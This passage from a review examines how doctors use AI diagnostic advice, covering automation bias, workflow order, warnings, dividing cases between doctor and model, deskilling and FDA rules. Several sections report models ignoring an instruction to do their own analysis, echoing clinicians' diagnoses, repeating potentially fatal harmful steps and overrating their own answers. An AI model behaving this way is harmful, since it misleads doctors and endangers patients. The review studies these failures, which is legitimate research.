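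These scores don't show which order is safer. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the physicians did before they saw its advice, so an order that draws them towards its answers will tend to raise their scores, even if they also follow its mistakes. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so the trial offers little evidence about how well each order protects patients when the advice is wrong.

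The expert-first group shows some of the harm. After the physicians saw the advice, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). The same count is impossible for the model-first group, because those physicians gave no answers before seeing the advice. A hospital that wants to know how often a model misleads its doctors therefore has a reason to collect their initial answers in at least some cases.

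It is less clear how much the joint table helped, because both groups had access to it. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design with the improvement, since physicians with ordinary GPT-4 had gained almost nothing on the same cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues. But the physicians in the newer trial pasted in the whole case, while those in the earlier one decided for themselves what to ask. The newer trial's physicians were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. In the expert-first group, some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the case.

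### When the model sees the doctor's answer

The expert-first group sent GPT-4 their own diagnoses along with the case. The model was instructed to ignore these and do its own analysis, but it didn't always do so. In the 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in the expert-first group, compared with 3% in the model-first group. The expert-first physicians had reached their initial diagnoses without the model's influence, but sharing them influenced the model. A doctor who finds her own three diagnoses in the model's list may take this as confirmation, when it partly reflects what she told the model.

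In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 versions of eight models, including different reasoning settings. Each version diagnosed each case alone and then again with notes representing a doctor's opinion. When the notes included the right diagnosis, the models listed it an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. This gain is of little use to a doctor who has already thought of the diagnosis, and the models could have achieved it by copying the notes.

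When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Newer models that reason at length therefore seem less likely to repeat a doctor's mistake. However, the notes came from researchers, and real doctors may express their suspicions differently.

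The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, and the models repeated, on average, 32.1% of those that expert raters had judged potentially fatal. The researchers ran every case 20 times, and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the share to 5.3%. Telling the three models tested that the doctor was unsure also recovered accuracy, without losing the benefit of good notes.

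A hospital could avoid much of the problem by having the model diagnose the case before it receives the doctor's answer. The doctor would save her diagnosis first, and the software would show both once the model had finished. This would take no more of her time than the expert-first workflow in the trial, and the model could still comment on her diagnosis afterwards.

### Delays, advice on request and written reasons

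*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Committing to an answer first is one form. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared it with two others in an experiment with 199 lay people. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated model identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

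Some participants saw the model's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. It shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No model | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
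| Right answers when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to stop and think reduced over-reliance, but they still did much worse on these meals than people without a model. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that people with the forcing designs were about five points less accurate when the advice was right. The calculation is rough and the loss could be due to chance, but it would explain why fewer mistakes from wrong advice brought no overall gain.

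Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who enjoy it less on the full task, which included choosing the replacement, but both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove.

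These results may not carry over to clinical decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the model's advice, particularly among people who dislike mental effort. Kraft and colleagues found a more hopeful result with eight professional sleep scorers, who counted arousals better when the advice came second.

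The added time is also greater for a radiologist with a long list of scans than for someone judging a dozen meals. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to her day if she could do nothing else meanwhile. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) argues that delaying the advice, or having clinicians analyse each case independently, gives up some of the efficiency the software could offer. Experts may also stop using advice that takes too much work. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found it so hard to reconcile their readings with a model's that they ignored the model entirely.

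Showing advice only on request avoids some of this work because the doctor can skip the advice in easy cases. But she may also skip it when she is confident and wrong, because she doesn't know that she needs a second opinion.

Hospitals could also require doctors to write down their reasons before accepting or rejecting advice. Le and colleagues asked for written reasons only in a separate experiment, because they expected the request to make people think harder and so change their decisions. This expectation is plausible, but they did not test whether writing reasons improves accuracy. Doctors who had to justify only disagreement might accept wrong advice to avoid the extra writing, so any such rule should probably require reasons for agreement too.

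### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

The forcing designs change when or how people see a recommendation, but people can still simply accept or reject it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that software for difficult decisions need not give one. A doctor could name each diagnosis she is considering, and the program would show evidence for and against it. Miller calls this *evaluative AI* and argues that it suits the way experts work, because they usually think of a few likely answers by intuition and then look for evidence that distinguishes them.

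Miller also warns against forcing experts to replace intuition with slow, deliberate reasoning. Their quick judgements draw on long experience, and he cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition did better than testing hypotheses step by step. His proposal would keep the doctor's quick first judgement and help the doctor test it. Exploring several options takes time, so he recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences.

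Le and colleagues built such a program using the *weight of evidence*, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 60% of cancerous nodules but only 15% of harmless ones have a spiky edge. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a spiky edge has a positive weight for cancer. If 10% of cancerous nodules and 30% of harmless ones contain a certain pattern of calcium, that pattern has a ratio of 1/3 and a negative weight. Adding the weights is the same as multiplying the ratios, which gives 4/3, so together the findings raise the odds of cancer by only a third. A doctor shown only the reasons for cancer would not see the calcium.

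In the main experiment, 302 lay people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third group saw evidence for and against each of the three price ranges, also without a prediction. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three ranges |
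|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Chose a different answer when the model was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing participants evidence on all three price ranges reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and gave the lowest error, without taking significantly longer. However, under-reliance rose by about 7 points. Hiding the prediction and showing only the evidence for it worked badly, and many participants ignored the evidence because they couldn't tell which price range it supported.

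The balance depends on how often the model is right. If the effects stayed the same and every person who avoided a wrong prediction then chose the right answer, the evidence-only design would produce more right answers only when

share of right predictions < 20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6) = 76%

Some people who avoided the wrong answer must have chosen the other wrong one, so the true limit is lower. If a model is right 95% of the time, hiding its prediction would probably lose more right answers than it gained, at least for lay people doing this task. The case for hiding the prediction therefore weakens as models improve, unless a rare wrong answer does much more harm than a missed right one.

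The program also did not fully hide the model's prediction. When all the options are equally likely at the start, as they were here, the prediction is the option with the highest total weight of evidence, so a participant could find it by adding up the weights. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price but the right answer was high, and in a follow-up experiment everyone who saw the evidence chose medium. The calculation also treated the features as independent, so it could count overlapping evidence twice, as a doctor with correlation neglect does.

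The idea has had little testing with doctors. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer, but a working tool doesn't show that dermatologists diagnose better with it. The joint table in the trial by Everett and colleagues also listed evidence for and against the physicians' own diagnoses. But the physicians also saw the model's diagnoses, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the evidence.

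The house-price program calculated the same weights whatever the user suspected. A language model, however, may produce more convincing evidence for a diagnosis if the doctor reveals that she favours it, just as it sometimes repeats diagnoses from her notes. She could guard against this by asking for the evidence on several diagnoses at once without indicating which one she prefers.

### Warnings beside the advice

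Another approach is to keep the recommendation on the screen and warn the doctor when it may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a warning on 72 physicians who already had training in language models. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

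Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a percentage and a coloured light showing how reliable the recommendation for that case seemed to be. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher across the six cases than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

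The coloured light is itself automated advice. Three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The trial's registered plan lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was rating its own advice. The light was to be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. A doctor who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may not have checked it any more carefully than one who accepts it because the light is green.

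The physicians received both cues or neither, so the trial can't show whether the general reminder, the light or the combination made the difference. This matters to a hospital because a line of text about average accuracy is easy to add, while the light needs other models to assess every recommendation. The higher average score also doesn't show whether the cues led physicians to reject some good advice.

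The light may work less well on a model's real mistakes than on planted ones. Researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations to make them wrong, so the errors were not ChatGPT's own. GPT-5.1 is more likely to rate an answer highly when it made the mistake itself, and other models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake. The light would then be green in some of the cases where the doctor most needs a warning.

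A red light would also be a weaker sign of wrong advice in ordinary use, where wrong advice is rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights mark a wrong one. If only a tenth are wrong, 100 recommendations produce red lights for 8 wrong ones and 18 right ones, so only 31% of red lights mark a wrong one. Doctors who found most of the warnings unnecessary might start to ignore them.

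### Telling doctors who is responsible

If doctors check less carefully because they feel they share the task with a machine, reminding them of their responsibility might help. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 licensed physicians on a Chinese research platform, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's advice and reasons, and could revise the diagnosis if it differed from the model's.

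The control group received no statement about responsibility. Participants in the *full responsibility* group were told that the physician was responsible for the outcome, and those in the *equal responsibility* group were told that physicians and the model's developers shared responsibility. The *dynamic responsibility* group saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the model disagreed.

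| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. Reminders at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), and these physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better. Sharing responsibility equally made the match worse. It also seemed to reduce accuracy, but the difference from the control group was not significant.

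The reason for these differences is uncertain. Physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did. If GPT-5.2 had nearly always been right, the additional changes should have made both groups more accurate. The equal group's lower accuracy suggests that some of its physicians abandoned correct diagnoses for wrong advice, or that chance made the group look worse. Diffused responsibility remains a possible explanation, but Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

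The procedure could not help when the physician and the model made the same mistake, because the physician went straight to the next case whenever their diagnoses agreed. Liu and Wu also warn that frequent reminders could lose their effect over time. They specified their analysis before collecting data but entered the experiment in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. Repeating the experiment with more physicians and a known share of wrong advice would show whether the reminders help physicians judge the advice or mainly encourage them to accept it.

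### What training does and does not achieve

Training adds no time to each case and could help doctors use advice in many settings. But knowing that models make mistakes does not enable a doctor to recognise a particular mistake. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course still scored lower when the model's advice contained planted errors.

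In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently noticed that it had changed their answers but could not reliably tell whether it had improved them.

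The weakest students improved most, though some of them may have been unlucky the first time. Every student attended the lecture, so the results can't show its effect. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures with practice cases and a discussion led by teachers. A teacher could go through the 26 answers that got worse and show each student what in the case should have led her to reject the chatbot's suggestion. Earlier experiments tentatively linked this kind of feedback to better joint results. A doctor using the model at work rarely gets such feedback unless somebody records her first reading, the advice and the eventual diagnosis.

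## Dividing cases between expert and model, and keeping the expert's skill

In the workflows described so far, the doctor and the model both judge every case. A hospital could instead let the model decide some cases alone, send others to a doctor, and combine the two opinions only where this works better than either alone. Doctors would then misuse advice less often, because they would see it in fewer cases. But the hospital would need a rule for dividing the cases, and doctors who hand over much of their work may lose the skill they need for the rest.

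### The deferral rule

A *deferral rule* sends each case to the expert or the model, whichever has the lower *expected loss*, the average harm from that decision-maker's errors in cases of that kind. Suppose a hospital counts a missed lung cancer as 20 units of harm and needless follow-up of a harmless nodule as 1. If a well-calibrated model gives a nodule a probability x of being cancer, dismissing it has an expected loss of 20x and following it up has an expected loss of 1 − x. The model's decision is whichever has the smaller loss. Suppose also that a doctor working without the model's score misses 30% of cancers and follows up 10% of harmless nodules. If these rates are the same at every score, her expected loss is 20 × 0.3x + 0.1(1 − x).

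| Model's score | Model's choice | Model's expected loss | Doctor's expected loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Dismiss | 0.10 | 0.13 | Model |
| 2% | Dismiss | 0.40 | 0.22 | Doctor |
| 10% | Follow up | 0.90 | 0.69 | Doctor |
| 60% | Follow up | 0.40 | 3.64 | Model |

The doctor should decide when the score is between about 0.7% and 13%. Her reading is worth having even when the score is as low as 2%, because a missed cancer does so much harm. If her time counts as 0.25 units per nodule, the range shrinks to between 2.5% and 9.4%. The hospital can add a third option, in which the doctor decides after seeing the score, and choose whichever of the three has the lowest loss.

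To use the rule, the hospital needs the doctor's error rates at each score, which it can get only from past cases with known outcomes. The shortcut of following either the doctor or the model, whichever is more confident, can fail even when both are perfectly calibrated, as the invented figures below show.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Patients who are ill | Answer of the more confident one |
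|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 20% | 20 | Healthy |
| 20 | 20% | 70% | 20 | Healthy |
| 80 | 20% | 20% | 0 | Healthy |
| 80 | 70% | 70% | 50 | Ill |

The doctor and the model are each right about 150 of the 200 patients. Following the more confident one gives only 130 right answers, because the less confident one is right whenever they disagree. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that if a fixed rule for combining calibrated estimates is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate member of the pair, it must in effect always follow the same member. The exception is a rule that lets one member decide only the "obvious" cases, where that member is certain and not just very confident. A hospital can do better than this limit if it knows from its records how the doctor's and the model's judgements relate to each other and to the truth.

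### Prediction sets

A model can also list every diagnosis it cannot exclude, called a *prediction set*, to show that a case is too uncertain for it to decide alone. A method called *conformal prediction* guarantees the set's *coverage*, which is how often it contains the right diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has 99 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the model's training data. For each patient, the software records the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 8%, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 8%. If the model gives a patient 70% for pneumonia, 15% for heart failure, 9% for a pulmonary embolism and 4% for cancer, the list includes the first three.

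If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability the model assigns to her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any position when the 100 patients' probabilities are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on her list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but a poor model will produce long lists.

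The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. If 950 of 1,000 patients have common diseases and the list includes the correct diagnosis for 94% of them, coverage is still 90% when the list includes it for only 14% of the 50 with rare diseases. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to lists of one diagnosis, which are the natural cases to leave to the model. If 60% of patients get such a list, those lists could be right only 84% of the time while the longer ones are right 99% of the time, so the hospital would have to check the single-diagnosis lists separately. The old cutoff may also no longer give 90% if the hospital starts to receive different patients or moves the software to another site.

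### An experiment in dividing the work

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to find the best division without testing every possible arrangement. Researchers measure V(x), the share of cases that people judge correctly when they see a calibrated probability x from the model. By itself, the model would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When all errors count equally, the model should decide alone if

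V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

They call V a *sufficient statistic* because a designer who knows V needs no other information about how people use the advice. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the designer chose which cases to send them or how much of the model's assessment to reveal.

In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they were less accurate than they would have been if they had followed it. In the second stage, new participants tested five arrangements based on these results.

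| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without GPT-4o's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with its probability | 72.3% |
| People, with only one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements between people and GPT-4o worked better than giving them all to either. Once the statements were divided, showing people the probability added almost nothing, because a probability near 50% gave them little information.

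When GPT-4o was confident, people overruled it too often, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of GPT-4o would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, gave about the right weight to their own readings but far too little to the model's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

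The predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the results in the second, so the assumption worked well enough in this experiment. The two sets of judgements were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The assumption may work less well for a radiologist and a model that read the same scan, because it usually fails when the person and the model have overlapping evidence.

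The researchers also used V to estimate how accurate people and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, would be together. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. Giving people the 13.9% of statements on which it was least certain would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, and having people decide every statement with its advice would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The small gain from people is also uncertain because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes by Sol that the researchers checked.

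### Cases that models cannot tell apart

An expert can be less accurate than a model on average and still know something useful about particular patients. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for these patients by first finding groups within which the available models are no help. A group S is *indistinguishable* to a set of models if, for every model f in the set,

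|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the models' input, Y is the true outcome and α is a small number. Within the group, no model's output rises or falls much with the outcome. If the expert's judgement does, she adds something that none of these models provides. She may have information the models lack, or she may use the same information in a way they can't. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple formula based on her judgement then predicts the outcome better than any of the models. Its average squared error within the group is lower than any model's by at least four times the square of the covariance between her judgement and the outcome, apart from a small allowance for α.

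They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to recognise atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, with the majority vote of five other radiologists taken as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the models were about equally good. But all eight models predicted atelectasis for 148 patients (29.6%). In this group, the first radiologist recognised 84.0% of the atelectasis cases and correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without it, all of whom the models had wrongly flagged.

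Alur and colleagues conclude that radiologists outperform every model in this group. They measure performance by correlation with the truth, which is zero for anyone who gives the same answer for every patient. The radiologists' results look less favourable when judged by plain accuracy. The published rates fit a group of 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. If so, the models were right about 106 of the 148, the first and third radiologists about 107 each, and the second about 97. Sending these patients to a radiologist for a final yes or no would therefore hardly reduce the number of errors, but it would replace some false alarms with missed cases.

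Her answer is more useful as evidence. When the first radiologist said no, the chance of a collapsed lung fell from 72% to 49%, which might justify another test before treatment. These patients are also indistinguishable only to a particular set of models, and a newer model might tell some of them apart.

### Four zones

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to dividing the work unless the hospital also knows whether the doctor and the model make mistakes on the same patients. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) define four zones by how accurate the doctor is relative to the model and how much their mistakes differ. Applying the deferral rule to each zone gives roughly these arrangements.

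| | Mostly the same errors | Mostly different errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Model more accurate** | The model decides, and a doctor's review adds little | The model decides most cases, and the doctor takes those where records show she does better |
| **Doctor more accurate** | The doctor decides, and the model's agreement adds little | Both judge the case, and the doctor looks again when they disagree |

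A task can move between zones when a hospital installs a better model. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argued that having doctors correct a model's errors is likely to make care worse when the model consistently outperforms them. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with this if people review every case, but they also suggest that people can take a small share of selected cases without lowering accuracy. The people in that experiment were amateurs, and a specialist with evidence the model lacks could add more.

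A few systems already decide without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in which software checked retinal photographs of 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. The software detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

### Fewer radiologists per mammogram

The most substantial field evidence on dividing work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, a model's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the trial, and the software also marked suspicious findings for them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the group screened with the model and 52,872 in the group given standard double reading, recruited between April 2021 and December 2022.

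*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final analysis, published in January. It adds results on *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines this analysis with the trial's earlier results, as Sánchez reports them.

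| | With the model | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with the model and found significantly more cancers. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that interval cancers did not become appreciably more common. They were 0.88 times as common with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that they became rarer. Fewer interval cancers were invasive with the model (75 against 89) and fewer were large or advanced (38 against 48), but these are descriptive counts. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the trial was not large enough to show superiority.

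Screening with the model found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them earlier may have allowed gentler treatment, or some may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

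A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports using a model to decide where a second reader is needed, but provides little evidence on letting it clear women by itself. Because the radiologists also had the software's marks, the trial can't show how much of the higher detection came from the marks and how much from concentrating double reading on high-risk women. It tested one system in one national programme, where two radiologists would otherwise read each mammogram. A country that uses one reader would have far less work to save.

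### Loss of skill

Doctors need their own skills to take over a model's uncertain cases or to work without it when it fails, but they may practise those skills less once they have the model. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, looked for a loss of skill in colonoscopy. Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their work is often measured by the share of patients in whom they find at least one. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that points out possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

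The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never used the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the organisation of work. Three months is also too short to show whether a decline lasts. Even if the software caused the decline, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to waiting for a prompt. A reminder might correct that more easily than a loss of skill.

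Sánchez searched for research up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured unassisted performance after a period of working with AI, so that review neither confirms nor contradicts the Polish result. The breast-screening readers who searched less when they had prompts offer some indirect support, but that experiment did not test them after a period of routine use.

If the decline is real, the software could still help patients overall. In two randomised trials, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points. If detection falls by 6.0 points whenever the software is off, patients would be better off on average if endoscopists used it in more than about 29% of colonoscopies with the larger gain, or 41% with the smaller. These thresholds are rough because the figures come from different hospitals, and less careful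 searching might also reduce the gain when the software is on.

Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced doctors because they have not yet acquired the skill. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* reports on a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that distinguishes losing a skill from *mis-skilling*, in which trainees learn the model's errors, and *never-skilling*, in which they never develop the skill. Dividing cases could make never-skilling more likely. If the model handles every easy scan, a new radiologist sees mostly ambiguous ones and has little chance to learn what a healthy lung looks like.

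A hospital could reserve a random sample of cases for doctors to judge without the model. This would give them practice and provide the error rates that the deferral rule requires. Patients in the sample might miss out on good advice, so it would be safer to have doctors judge each case first and then see the model's advice. Nobody has yet shown that either arrangement preserves skill.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how well doctors perform without AI and how often they override it. A department would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period for such an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged 76 each across both periods, so a hospital could not reliably tell which of them had got worse.

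Skilled doctors can also fail to notice that a model is performing badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor can judge whether the patient behind an alert is ill, but she can't work out the model's error rate from a handful of patients, and she gets no alert for the cases it misses.

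## What the law asks of explanations and of the people who use them

A doctor can't measure a model's error rate from her own patients, so somebody else has to check the software before she uses it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this, but only if the software counts as a medical device, which depends partly on whether a professional can review the reasons for its advice. The European Union's AI Act also relies on people to notice a system's mistakes, but their ability to do so doesn't exempt the software from the Act.

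### When American software escapes regulation

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
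3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that replaced a 2022 version. The agency issued the current text on 29 January, with a small correction to the version of 6 January, and the consultancy Innolitics transcribed it in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate. Many of its examples come in pairs that differ in one respect.

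| FDA does not intend to regulate | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Does the same but also analyses the image |
| Estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Estimates the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

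A model that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how good its heat maps or other explanations are. Independent review matters most for software that works from text and single measurements, including language models that read case histories.

### What the software has to show

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the doctor four kinds of information:

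- what the software is for, and which professionals and patients it is meant for
- what information it uses, how to obtain it, and how good the data must be
- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, with a description of the data and the results of clinical studies
- what is known and unknown about this patient, such as a missing test result.

Developers may use other methods if they also allow independent review. The FDA wants the most useful details first, because too much information can be as unhelpful as too little.

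The guidance describes a program that lists treatments for kidney failure and can qualify for the exemption. It names the guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports any missing information. Another program suggests what to do after a mammogram, using the written report and the rest of the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, how independent the test data were, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA treats this program as a device.

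These requirements are closer to Fok and Weld's idea of an explanation that lets people check an answer than to faithfulness. The kidney program's explanation can meet both standards, because the program reaches its recommendation by matching the patient to the guideline. But a language model might cite the same guideline correctly even if the referral letter had determined its answer.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has not explained how AI products such as medical chatbots could meet the criteria. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that a developer might have to describe. The fourth criterion also concerns the software's purpose. A developer may sometimes need to test the software with users, but the law sets no minimum share of errors that users must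 catch.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

According to the FDA, software for critical, urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. An alarm for sepsis is therefore a device even if it lists its reasons. The agency argues that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with a single paper from 2004.

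Newer evidence modestly supports the rule. A countdown made the experts in the pathology experiment rely slightly more on the model's estimates. But time alone doesn't protect people from wrong advice. Trained physicians who had more than an hour for six cases still scored lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors.

In 2022 the FDA expected software to offer a list of options, even where only one made clinical sense. The agency still reads the law that way, but under its 2026 guidance it does not intend to enforce the requirement when only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington points out that the FDA has not defined when only one option is appropriate.

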